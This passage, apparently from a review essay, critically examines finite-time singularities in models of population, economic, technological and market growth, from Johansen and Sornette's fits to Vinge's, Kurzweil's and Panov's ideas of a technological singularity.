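In the version with steps, M is finite at every date because each step adds a finite number to a finite number. M can therefore be calculated past t*, where the continuous solution no longer exists. Bellina and colleagues conclude that singularities come from the continuous limit, while real systems are discrete. They also point out that outside limits, such as a shortage of resources, are what actually slow a system down, and that their equations include no such limits. They therefore call the value of t* "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration".

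The argument about limits is sound, since an equation with no term for food or fertility can't predict when either will run short. The argument about discreteness is much weaker. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) studies the same growth equation and concludes the opposite, that the *absence* of an infinity is an artefact of the steps. If every combination of two or more elements succeeds, 2 elements become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸, and the next number is far larger than the number of particles in the observable universe. The paper explains that a new element can replace an old one in any existing combination, so it at least doubles the options, and the next element takes at most half as long to arrive. Intervals that keep halving add up to a finite time, and only the fixed length of a step prevents infinitely many elements from arriving in that time.

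Discrete steps help little in the case of world population. With 3 billion people in 1960 and Yakovenko's constant C of 2.63×10¹¹, the continuous law gives an infinite population in about 2048. In the discrete version, each 25-year step, roughly a generation, adds 25·N²/C people, where N is the population at the start of the step.

| Year | Continuous law (billions) | 25-year steps (billions) |
|---|---|---|
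| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1985 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 2035 | 21 | 7.9 |
| 2060 | No solution | 14 |
| 2085 | No solution | 32 |
| 2110 | No solution | 130 |

Two steps later, in 2160, there are nearly 290 trillion people, or about two for every square metre of land. Discrete steps keep the population finite, but it still grows explosively. Births also don't happen in batches 25 years apart. With steps of one year, the population passes 100 billion in 2049 and a trillion by 2053, so the delay is only a few years, and shorter steps reduce it further.

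Bellina and colleagues forecast milestones using a different kind of step, which doesn't even remove the infinity. They start from the last gap in the Modis–Kurzweil list, which they take to be the 45 years from 1970 to 2015. Their fit gives β = 0.513, which puts the continuous t* at 1970 + 45/0.513, or about 2058. In the discrete version, each milestone raises the rate by a factor of 1 + β, so the next two gaps are about 30 and 20 years, with milestones in 2045 and 2065. They call the 2065 date speculative, but because it falls after 2058, they take it to illustrate that a singularity has no meaning in the discrete model. But the gaps after that are about 13, 9 and 6 years, and the whole infinite series fits in before about 2103, as with the bouncing ball. The discrete model still has a singularity, exactly one 45-year gap later than the continuous one.

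The natural cutoff for milestones is the time one takes to happen. Korotayev's fit to the same list puts milestones about 12 hours apart when one day is left before 2029, and about half an hour apart when one hour is left. But the list consists of events on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and the Internet. If two such events have to be at least ten years apart, the formula stopped applying in about 2008.

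### Changes that remove the singularity

A better argument for this reading is that small, plausible changes to a growth equation can remove t* without much effect on the early part of the curve.

Some changes to the equation can delay the explosion without preventing it. Cortês and colleagues let a fixed share of the elements disappear at every step. In one of their examples, the explosion comes after 85 steps if there are no losses, and after 686 steps if losses are 0.4999 percent a step. Losses of 0.5 percent would cancel growth, and above that level the elements die out. Unless losses at least match growth at the start, new combinations eventually outnumber the elements lost.

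Ageing is more effective. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, suppose that each invention draws on k earlier ones, and that people use an invention less as newer ones pile up. They first let its usefulness fall as a power of the number of inventions made since, with an exponent γ. The growth law becomes

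dN/dt ∝ N^((1 − γ)k),

so there is a singularity only if (1 − γ)k is greater than 1. Suppose that inventions come from pairs, so that k = 2. With γ = 0.4 the exponent is 1.2 and the curve has a t*. With γ = 0.5 growth is exactly exponential, and with γ = 0.6 it is slower than exponential. A moderate difference in how quickly technology ages therefore decides whether t* exists.

They then let usefulness fall exponentially, so that very old inventions drop out of use completely. For pairs, the law is

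dN/dt = μ′·(1 − e^(−γN))²,

where μ′ is a constant. While N is small, the right-hand side is close to μ′γ²N², which is hyperbolic growth. When N is large it is just μ′, and inventions arrive at a constant rate. Old inventions collect in what Solé and colleagues call a "black hole", from which nobody draws any more, and the stock of usable ones stops growing.

In Solé and colleagues' worked example, which starts with 5,000 inventions, the early hyperbola becomes infinite at time 250. The full equation gives about 144,000 inventions at that time and about 2 million at time 270, when the total is growing by nearly 200,000 per unit of time. An analyst with only the early data would find that a hyperbola fits well and would calculate a t* at which nothing becomes infinite. They did not try to reproduce real patent numbers, so the model shows that ageing can prevent a singularity but not how fast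 technology really ages.

Patents are another case in which combination produces no singularity. Each US patent carries codes for the technologies it uses, and Bellina and colleagues treat patents as combinations of these codes. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes. At the 2020 total of 160,586 codes, one new code goes with about 821 new patents. But for most of the record the number of codes grew linearly over time, so the number of patents grew exponentially, with no t*. The combinations are as numerous as in the milestone model, but the feedback is missing because a new patent doesn't automatically become a new ingredient.

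A fit can also miss explosive growth that comes later. Cortês and colleagues simulated a system in which elements mostly change one at a time, at 1 percent a step, and combine only very rarely. For about 200 steps the system grows exponentially, and a curve fitted to those steps would have no t*. Then, at around 17 elements, combinations become the main source of growth and the system explodes. There is essentially no warning of this during the exponential phase, because the combination term is still too small to see.

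### How t* moves with the data

If t* were a property of the world, estimates of it should stay roughly the same as new data come in, and at first they did. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner applied the hyperbolic law to the 1972 population of 3.73 billion and found 54 years left, which again gives 2026.

Later data gave different answers. Bellina and colleagues refitted four records:

| Record | Earlier estimate of t* | Refit |
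|---|---|---|
| World population | 2026.87 ± 5.5 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| World output | 2047 (Roodman's median) | 2048 ± 0.4 |
| Modis–Kurzweil list | 2029 | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov's list | 2027 | 2016 ± 3 |

The two population dates are 57 years apart, far more than either error allows. These errors measure how precisely the data fix t* if the law is true, and don't account for the possibility that it is false. Although the refit used data up to 2020, after growth had slowed, it gives an increase of about 120 million people a year, while the actual increase from 2020 to 2023 averaged 75 million. Bellina and colleagues consider that good agreement, though the refit's figure is 60 percent too high. With 8 billion people and 75 million more each year, the hyperbolic law would now put t* at around 2130, and the time left until t* has been growing.

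With β = 0.513, each year added to the last gap between milestones moves t* by about two years. The dates Bellina and colleagues use for the Modis–Kurzweil list also look wrong. They put the milestone that covers the transistor, the structure of DNA and the start of the Cold War in 1970, although all three date from the late 1940s and early 1950s. They probably read a list that counts years back from 2000 as counting back from 2020. Moving every date twenty years earlier would change their t* from 2058 to 2038, and the milestone they expect in 2045 would have been due in 2025.

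They also misread the 1960 paper's remark about Charlemagne and Napoleon. They take it to mean that Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time, around 1100, and Napoleon 30 years after his, in the 1840s. The 300 and 30 years are margins of error around 2027, which narrowed as the evidence improved. The date t* therefore held fairly steady while population followed the hyperbola, and moved only recently, once population left it.

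With so many dates, an occasional match with a real event is no surprise. One fit to output per person gave 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, which Bellina and colleagues regard as a coincidence.

### When a failing equation coincides with an event

The physical cases seem to count against this reading. A neck of water breaks, and a bouncing ball comes to rest, at almost exactly t*, so in both cases t* marks a physical event and not only a defect in the equations.

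t* can be a good guide to when growth will slow, even if the equation leaves out whatever slows it, because a hyperbola rises so steeply at the end that it reaches any very high ceiling just before t*. With Yakovenko's constant, it reaches a ceiling of 20 billion people 13 years before t* and a ceiling of 100 billion less than three years before. In the ageing model of Solé and colleagues, the early hyperbola becomes infinite at time 250, and the percentage growth rate peaks at about 262 and then declines. An analyst who took 250 as the approximate date of a change in the pattern of growth would have been nearly right, without knowing anything about ageing. So Bellina and colleagues go too far if they mean that t* can never help to date a slowdown. It at least sets a latest possible date for the change, since growth that follows a hyperbola has to depart from it before t*.

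A deadline can serve as an estimate only if the growth continues undisturbed until close to t*, and a fitted curve can't establish that it will. Physicists knew this about the neck of water from independent measurements of surface tension and the size of molecules. Nobody had comparable knowledge about population in 1960. The growth rate began to fall after 1970, when the 1960 curve still had more than fifty years left and fewer than 4 billion people were alive. According to Ediev, it fell because most children already survived and parents wanted fewer children.

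## The reading that a crisis or abrupt regime change is near

Johansen and Sornette's 2001 paper is the most detailed argument that t* marks an abrupt change. When it was published, the growth rate of world population had been falling for three decades. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition, not as evidence against a singularity, because real systems bend away from a singular curve before t*.

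### The fits behind 2052

Johansen and Sornette used United Nations estimates of population and the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, both from year 0 to 1998. They added six share indices: the Dow Jones, which a research foundation had extended back to 1790, the S&P from 1871, and four regional or world indices that mostly start around 1920. They fitted the logarithms of output and share prices to reduce the effect of inflation. With t* fixed at 2040, 2050 or 2060, a power law fitted all six indices much better than an exponential.

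When they let the fit choose the date, the answers were late and unreliable, so they added a log-periodic oscillation. For population the formula is

N = A + (t* − t)^z × [B + C·cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)].

The cosine produces the wave, and each cycle is shorter than the one before by a factor of e^(2π/ω), which is 2.7 in the best fit. In that fit, t* is 2056, and the average error is about a quarter of the plain power law's.

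The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the formula has seven adjustable parameters and the population record has only 18 points. Only four of those points come from the first 1,500 years, during which the fitted curve oscillates about three and a half times. A second solution, with a somewhat different oscillation frequency, puts the singularity in 2079.

To see how stable the date was, they repeated the fit with some of the data removed. These are the results when the record stops at different years:

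| Last year of data | Fitted t* | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

They treated the 1970 result as an outlier and took 2052 ± 10 from the rest. But the last column is a problem for the whole exercise, because the singularity stayed roughly 60 years away even after thirty more years of data. If population had been following the fitted curve, t* would have stayed at 2034 and the time left would have fallen to about 34 years.

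For the Dow, they fitted a longer formula, with nine adjustable numbers, to about 2,500 monthly prices. They rejected most of the fits because some of the fitted numbers were implausible. The remaining five put t* at 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007, and the errors of the best two differ by less than 0.01 percent. In the 2053 fit, the index climbs to about 80 billion, and only its slope becomes infinite at t*. That fit puts the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

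### How several quantities can blow up together

The fits gave similar dates for population and the economy, and Johansen and Sornette explained this with equations from growth economics. In these equations, existing technology helps people invent more technology, with strength θ, and capital helps them with strength β. If population is constant, technology alone has a singularity only if θ is greater than 1. If technology also raises output, and people invest part of that output as new capital, technology and capital become infinite together whenever θ + β is greater than 1.

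A growing population can have the same effect. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, give an example in which capital grows in step with population. If A is technology, L is population and the units make the constants equal to 1, their equations are

dA/dt = L·A

dL/dt = L·A^(3/4).

With a fixed population, technology grows exponentially. With fixed technology, population grows exponentially. Neither has a t*. When both can change, each raises the other's growth rate, and the solution is

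L ∝ 1/(t* − t) and A ∝ 1/(t* − t)^(4/3).

Population follows the 1960 hyperbola exactly. The two quantities must become infinite on the same date, because if one did so first, it would make the other's growth rate infinite as well.

In these equations, technology is part of the loop that produces the singularity. Johansen and Sornette therefore argued that no innovation "of the preceding kind" could prevent the end of the present era, even though people usually expect new technology to overcome the limits to growth.

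The equations show how population and output could share a singularity date. But linked quantities would share a date whether or not it meant anything, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The singularity also depends on L responding to A as the second equation assumes. If richer and better educated people choose to have fewer children, L stops responding this way. Once L is constant, A grows only exponentially and the singularity disappears. The equations also have no term for famine, pollution or war, so nothing in them makes the end of the acceleration a crisis.

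### Rounding and the scenarios for what follows

Johansen and Sornette say the population curve bends away from the singularity early because of friction and the finite size of every real system, as with Euler's disk. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had already built such a bend into his population curve. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before t*. They point out that 80 years is only 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied, so the change still counts as sharp on that scale.

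The 4 percent figure depends on where the record begins. Yakovenko's fast hyperbola begins in about 1700, and 80 years is 23 percent of the time from then to 2052. The comparison with the disk doesn't help either, because the disk leaves its curve about 3 milliseconds before t*, which is 0.03 percent of the ten seconds that Thorne and colleagues filmed.

In their gloomiest scenario for the new regime, humanity enters a severe recession as it slowly kills the planet, as a cancer kills its host. Terrorism spreads, and a rich minority lives behind fortifications. In a milder scenario, industry adapts to ecological limits. They saw some signs of this in the 1990s, when wind power grew by 26 percent a year and solar power by 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for coal and oil. They also suggest that a massive transfer of resources from rich to poor countries might avoid the singularity.

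In another scenario, people come to value knowledge and art above material wealth. They would then use fewer of the Earth's resources, because any number of people can share an idea. Finally, new discoveries might let people settle other planets. Growth would then accelerate again toward another singularity, probably centuries later.

### Market crashes as the model

Demographers usually forecast population by breaking it down by age and region, but Johansen and Sornette preferred world totals. They compared the problem to predicting when a loaded material will fail, where the total noise of cracking is more informative than a close study of single cracks. They also drew on the stock market, where they had already fitted the same kind of curve to bubbles lasting from one to eight years. They suspected that singularities occur on every time scale, so that two centuries of share prices could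 behave like one very long bubble.

In the theory of market crashes, traders imitate one another, much as neighbouring magnets in the Ising model line up. As imitation grows stronger, so does the risk that everyone will sell at once, and the price has to rise faster to reward those who stay. At t* the risk of a crash per day becomes infinite, while the price stays finite. A crash is most likely around then, but the bubble can also end without one. MIT Technology Review (2009) noted that a bubble's end may be only a change from faster-than-exponential growth to some other behaviour.

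Evidence from past crashes persuaded supporters of this reading. In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit collected eight crashes between 1929 and 1998 that followed the pattern. They knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that came after a long bubble and lacked the pattern.

Forecasts are a harder test. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen counted nine predictions over 20 years. Five succeeded, four were false alarms, and they missed at least one crash. They argued that this was much better than tossing a coin, because crashes are rare. They are right about the arithmetic, since if 11 of the 120 two-month periods contained a crash, nine random guesses would find fewer than one on average.

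Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. Brée and Joseph, in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010), examined Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of 25 percent within 60 weekdays of a one-year high, which gave 11 crashes. The fitted numbers lay in the range that supposedly identifies a coming crash for only seven of them. They also checked 30 fits from earlier papers, and 18 implied that the price should fall during part of the bubble. That contradicts the mechanism, since traders who expect a fall have no reason to accept the risk of a crash. However, the fit could have been used to predict the fall that began in late 2007.

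Brée and Joseph report two other checks. Using Dow data from 1912 to 2000, Graf von Bothmer and Meister tested a version that rules out expected falls. It gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 periods that were followed by a crash within a year. Laloux and colleagues found two forecasts that had been published in advance, one right and one wrong.

The oscillations are also doubtful. Feigenbaum, in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, looked at the changes in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 1986, most of the run-up to the crash of 1987, and found no statistically significant oscillation. *On the nature of the stock market* repeated the fit every day around the fall of April 2000. The number of warnings rose shortly before the fall, but there were too many false alarms for the method to be very useful.

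Sornette also publicly forecast that the S&P 500 would begin a fall of about 30 percent by the end of 2003 and recover from early 2005, according to *Bear market to return with a vengeance, says physicist*. The index rose about 9 percent in 2004.

The best-designed test used sealed forecasts, as Sornette's group now does for the Axial volcano. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles in November 2010 and gave likely end dates for 25 of them. They unsealed the forecasts in May 2011 and scored each one from −1 to 1, a method they call "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 dates got the best score and at least three got the worst.

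At least 21 of the 27 assets had a major fall within three days of the last data in the analysis, so most of the forecasts succeeded or failed together, and the 25 successes shouldn't be counted as separate. Also, 23 of the 25 wider date ranges had already begun when the researchers sealed the file. In effect, the researchers correctly forecast that many bubbles were ending that month.

The method may have some skill at forecasting in markets, though with many false alarms and misses. Researchers can measure its error rate there because new bubbles form every few years. There is only one curve for world population, so nobody can measure how often such a curve ends in a crisis.

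### Population and carbon dioxide

Hüsler and Sornette studied population again, using newer data and a simpler formula without waves. The formula puts t* at 1988 when fitted to data from 1850–1965, and at 3939 when fitted to data from 1970–2008. An exponential fits the later data just as well. They concluded that population growth had settled at about 1 percent a year, with no sign of stopping.

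This changes the crisis reading more than they acknowledged. If t* was 1988, the regime change it signaled was the slowdown of the 1960s, which had already happened when Sornette forecast a transition around 2052. They still insisted that demographers had misunderstood the 1960 paper by taking its singularity literally, but in their own fit the new regime was ordinary exponential growth.

They looked for the danger in carbon dioxide instead. A singular curve with t* in 2129 fitted atmospheric carbon dioxide over the whole period from 1850 to 2009 better than an exponential did. Their exponential fits, which allow for a constant background level, gave a growth rate of 0.66 percent a year before 1954 and 1.6 percent after 1959. They took this as a sign of a coming "drastic change of regime".

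Their published version of 2014 instead found that carbon dioxide had accelerated faster than exponentially only until 1990 and had gradually decelerated since, with growth of about 2 percent a year in the last decade. The supposed warning sign had therefore ended about twenty years before they announced it. The singular curve added nothing to the case for concern about carbon dioxide, which is dangerous even if it grows at a steady 2 percent or doesn't grow at all, because the warming depends on how much of it is in the air.

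### Blow-up and branching

Sergei Kurdyumov and his colleagues at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow reached a similar view from the study of heat. They considered a material that conducts heat better as it gets hotter, and that contains a source of heat which also strengthens with temperature:

∂T/∂t = ∂/∂x (T^σ ∂T/∂x) + T^β.

Here T is temperature, x is position, and σ and β set the strength of conduction and heating. If β is greater than 1, the temperature can become infinite at a finite time, which Kurdyumov's school called a blow-up regime. The heat spreads outward as it grows if β is less than σ + 1, and concentrates in shrinking hot spots if β is greater. A structure of several hot spots lasts only if they all heat up in step, and near t* a tiny disturbance is enough to put them out of step and break the structure apart.

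Kurdyumov and the philosopher Elena Knyazeva applied this to societies, proposing that rapidly growing, concentrated civilisations would become unstable near t* and might survive by switching in time to a slower regime in which activity spreads out again. In this version of the crisis reading, unlike most, the instability follows from an equation. But nobody has shown that societies obey the equation, or measured σ and β for any society. A growth curve couldn't determine σ, because the peak temperature rises as 1/(t* − t)^(1/(β−1)) whatever the value of σ. Two systems with the same curve could therefore behave in opposite ways, one spreading out and the other shrinking to a point.

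Milestone series like Panov's converge in the middle of this century, and Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian psychologist and historian, thought this marked a branching point with three possible continuations: collapse, a long stabilisation, or an ascent to a new level of complexity. The outcome would depend on what he called techno-humanitarian balance, meaning whether a society's habits of self-restraint keep up with the power of its technology. He argued that societies whose restraint falls behind destroy themselves.

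Nazaretyan's hypothesis about restraint is worth studying whether or not any series converges. The three branches are much less informative, because a civilisation must decline, stay level or advance after any date.

### A population equation and a comparison with cancer

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, propose a single equation for the last 12,000 years of population, which they adapted from the physics of glass:

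dy/dt = (y/τ)·e^(Ky),

where y is population, τ is a time scale and K is a number that may change from one era to another. With K = 0 this is exponential growth. A positive K makes growth speed up with size, and the curve has a singularity. A negative K makes it slow down. They find that K changed from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. Had it stayed positive, the population could have become infinite as early as 2053. Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*, which covered the journal version in May 2026, gives 2078 for this runaway case.

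Their crisis scenario is a separate calculation in which K stays negative, so there is no singularity, and the Earth can suddenly support only 2 billion people. The population then halves by 2064. It falls because they set the limit at a quarter of the present population. The past 12,000 years of data don't provide that limit or a date for it. Zaccone told Gizmodo that the scenario is "not a forecast" and that the current path is relatively stable. Without a limit, the equation also gives nearly 74 billion people in 2260, so it is a poor guide to the distant future.

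Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, develops the comparison with cancer that also appears in the 2001 paper. He argues that just as a cell must collect several mutations before it becomes cancerous, society had to pass at least six difficult steps before the Industrial Revolution, which he dates to 1700. World output has doubled about every 38 years since 1750, and he expects this growth to continue until it overwhelms the planet, as a tumour overwhelms a patient.

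The statistical part of the argument is weak. Six steps should make output before 1700 rise roughly as the sixth power of time, but when Naudé fitted the existing estimates, he got a power of 0.6. He then recalculated historical output to match the sixth power, which assumes what the data were supposed to show.

His physical limit is a better argument. All the energy that people use ends up as heat. If energy use keeps growing at 2.3 percent a year, then within 400 years people will release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and a little later the oceans will boil. If a superintelligent AI raised economic growth to 35 percent a year, and energy use followed, he gives about 26 years to the same point. (His assumption that energy use would grow by 31.5 percent a year actually gives 30.)

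This shows that growth in energy use has to stop, and why. It doesn't show that a crisis will stop it, since people can stop increasing their energy use long before the oceans boil. The argument also doesn't depend on a singularity, because Naudé uses exponential growth throughout and derives his deadline from the physics of heat rather than from a fitted t*.

### Whether any upheaval could fail to confirm it

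Johansen and Sornette give a date of 2052 ± 10, but they also say that the transition began around 1970. In practice, this widens the window from 20 years to the whole period from 1970 to 2062, which includes the fall of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020.

Such a window could contain a crisis by chance. Their paper ends with a list by Nottale, Chaline and Grou of 14 economic crises in Western civilisation since 6500 BCE. The most recent are in 1830, 1880, 1935 and 1975, or one every 40 to 55 years. At that rate, a 20-year window placed at random has about a 40 percent chance of containing a crisis, and a 92-year window is certain to contain at least one.

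Nottale and his coauthors fitted their list of crises with a series that converges on 2080 ± 30, with the time left before that date shrinking by a factor of 1.32 from each crisis to the next. Continuing the series from 1975 gives crises near 2000, 2020 and 2034. Most decades would offer some event that could be matched to a predicted crisis, so matching the first date to the bursting of the dot-com bubble and the second to the pandemic is weak evidence for the series.

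The crisis of 2008 shows how such matches arise. In *On the dynamics of the world demographic transition and financial-economic crises forecasts* (2012), Korotayev and two colleagues fitted log-periodic curves to the price of oil. They write that the crisis could have been forecast in 2007 to within a month, but they showed this only after it had happened. They make a similar claim about using the price of gold to forecast a second wave of the crisis in July and August 2011. The fit to output per person gave 2005, and two of the five Dow fits from 2001 gave 2007 and 2009, on either side of the crisis.

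Those two fits had errors about 16 percent larger than the best one, which gave 2053. Nobody in 2001 had a reason to prefer them. The fits gave dates from 2005 to 2080, so some fit will be close to almost any event.

Citing these matches as evidence also confuses different claims. A curve fitted to a few years of oil prices concerns a bubble in oil. Even if it gave the right month, it would not be evidence for or against a singularity in two thousand years of population data. Nor was the 2008 crisis a change of regime in the theory's sense, since world output fell only slightly in 2009 and was growing again in 2010.

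Supporters of the method sometimes credit it with events that it shouldn't explain. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) lists the crash of 2020 among the method's successes, next to those of 1929 and 1987. But the theory is about crashes that markets produce from within, through imitation, and the crash of 2020 followed the spread of a new virus.

Very mild events can also count as the predicted crisis or regime change. The "critical point" that Korotayev and his colleagues expect in the early 2050s is when world population peaks and may begin to decline. If a population peak, a recession, a move to renewable energy and the settlement of other planets would all confirm the reading, only continued acceleration could refute it, and no population or economy can accelerate to infinity.

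The reading adds to that certainty the claim that the change will be abrupt or harmful. For population, the evidence so far is against this claim, since growth has slowed over half a century, mainly because parents have chosen to have fewer children. For output, the claim is still open, but nobody has stated it in a form that could be proved wrong. Such a forecast might say that world output will drop by a fifth between 2042 and 2062 and not recover for a generation.

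## The reading that a new mode of evolution begins

Most people who have heard of "the singularity" associate it with machine intelligence, not with a curve fitted to world population. The word was in use before anyone had published a t* for population. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The acceleration seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

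The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it gives no date, cause or curve. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than simply going to infinity, so it approaches no single value. Ulam doesn't explain whether von Neumann meant the term technically. He adds that von Neumann forecast the events leading to the Second World War very well, but then wrongly expected another calamity almost as soon as the war ended.

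### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) cites von Neumann's remark but thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential event is the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer, in a network, through close links between people and computers, or through biology. Such an intelligence could design a better one in less time, as the statistician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s. Vinge compares the change to the rise of humans, who can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die. Machines would speed this up again, and he expects our present models to be useless from then on.

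In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) says explicitly that nothing has to become infinite for a new mode of evolution to begin. He lists Johansen and Sornette's paper among his references and notes that it arrives at strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction". The transition might take years, without a clear beginning or end, or it might take less than 100 hours, and only the fast version would look much like a point in time.

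In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on population or milestones. He also wrote that if the event was not going to happen, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of such complex machines. His version is easier to test than the crisis reading, since superhuman intelligence could plainly fail to appear by 2030.

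### Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil, whose milestone list Korotayev fitted, treats the acceleration as a law. In Kurzweil (2004), *What's Your Law?*, each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to advance faster. Evolution created humans, and humans created technology, which they now use to create the next generation of technology. Kurzweil divides cosmic history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and an epoch in which the universe "wakes up". He sees the shrinking gaps between milestones as a single process running through all six epochs.

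*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his two best-known dates. By 2029 an AI will be able to do everything that any human can do, and by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings. If the count starts from human level in 2029, intelligence has to double roughly every six months, which is extremely fast but finite in 2045 and afterwards. (Korotayev objects that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, and an exponential has no singularity.)

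Korotayev's fit to the Modis–Kurzweil list also gives 2029, but the match is a coincidence. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil explains that he bases his projections on mathematical models of particular technologies, such as computers, communications and genetic scanning. In the fit, the rate of milestones becomes infinite in 2029, whereas Kurzweil expects machines to match people that year and puts the Singularity in 2045. Historians of the whole cosmos sometimes combine the two ideas. They count eight great thresholds so far, and Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil's hypothesis would put the ninth at around 2045, a date that comes from computing trends.

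### Panov's civilisation after the singularity

Unlike Kurzweil, Panov starts from the t* of a milestone series, made up of nineteen revolutions that each resolved a crisis. Near t*, the intervals between crises would shrink toward zero. He calls this "a crisis of crises" in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*. He regards the infinity as a mathematical artefact, but concludes that a scaling law which has held for about four billion years must give way to another. He expects the change to take roughly the first half of this century.

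Panov came to the subject through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and the puzzle of why astronomers see no other civilisations if they are common. He reasons that a civilisation has only a few decades of technology before its singularity, so any that we might contact must have survived one. In his view, the survivors must have learned to restrain aggression, consume less, cooperate across their planet and care for their environment almost by instinct. He doesn't think they could escape their problems by moving into space, because they would have too little time and too few resources.

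Next, Panov expects science to decline. Each discovery costs more than the last, so discoveries become rarer, the public loses interest, and funding falls further. A civilisation would then need another source of knowledge, and Panov suggests messages from other civilisations. Civilisations would relay one another's histories and art, eventually forming a "galactic cultural field".

This frugal, inward-looking society is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's. Only the claim that the old law must end comes from the curve. The argument for restraint doesn't depend on it, because a civilisation that can't control its weapons is in danger whether or not its milestones converge. Panov warns that induction can suggest such ideas but can't prove them, and that ideas drawn from the time before the singularity may fail after it. He later seems to have expected a very different future after the same t*.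 Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, summarises a later chapter in which Panov expects people to colonise space and science combined with AI to become the new means of discovery.

In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues describe two "arms" of evolution: the development of matter after the Big Bang, which slowed down, and the development of life and society, which sped up. A new arm might begin near t*, perhaps one that slows down like the first. An AI able to improve itself might evolve apart from people, much as heavy elements exist without the stars that made them. Or human and artificial minds might combine, as simple cells once combined into complex ones. They say they aren't sure these questions are correctly formulated.

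### Innovations that postpone the singularity

In another version, new modes begin repeatedly, and each one moves t* further into the future. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared cities of different sizes in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* and found that wages, patents and serious crimes increase faster than population. They grow as N^β, where N is the population and β is between about 1.1 and 1.3. With β = 1.2, a city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much of each.

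They then assumed that a city uses what it produces either to maintain its people or to add new ones:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N.

Here Y₀ sets the scale of production, R is the amount of resources needed to maintain a person for a year, and E is the amount needed to add one. If β is less than 1, the city grows to a fixed size and stops, as an animal does. If β is greater than 1 and production exceeds maintenance, growth speeds up. Once the city is large enough that maintenance matters little, the equation is close to the general growth law with ε = β − 1, and it has a t*. In practice resources run short before t*. If production no longer covers maintenance, the city shrinks and eventually collapses, unless an innovation changes the constants first.

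The formula for the time left, 1/(εg), shows how such a reset works. Take ε = 0.2 and ignore the resources used for maintenance. A city growing at 5 percent a year has 100 years left. After 20 years its population has tripled, it is growing at 6.25 percent, and 80 years remain. If an innovation then changes the constants so that growth drops to 5.56 percent, the singularity is 90 years away.

The first innovation came when a fifth of the time left had passed. If the next comes at the same stage, it must come 18 years later. By then the city is growing at 6.94 percent and has 72 years left. Another reset lowers growth to 6.17 percent and raises the time left to 81 years, so the following innovation must come about 16 years after that. The two resets move t* from year 100 to year 110 and then to year 119.

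The intervals of 20, 18, 16.2 years and so on add up to a finite time, as the bouncing ball's flights do. Here the total is 200 years. The city would need infinitely many innovations by year 200, so the resets only postpone the singularity. Averaged over many cycles, the population still follows a singular curve, with ε about 0.09 instead of 0.2.

The intervals shrink only because each reset undoes just part of the preceding acceleration. If every innovation brought growth back to 5 percent, the next would always come 20 years later. The city would triple every 20 years, which is exponential growth on average, and the sequence would have no t*.

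Bettencourt and colleagues derive the shortening time between innovations from population alone. They estimate that a city of a million people has about 50 years before its singularity, and with β = 1.1 their formula gives a city of ten million about 40. But if nothing except its population had changed, the city would still be on its original curve, with the same t*. To prove that innovations must come faster, they would need to know how much each one changes the constants, which the equation doesn't determine. Their direct evidence is the history of New York City, where successive periods of accelerating growth became shorter, with brief slowdowns between them.

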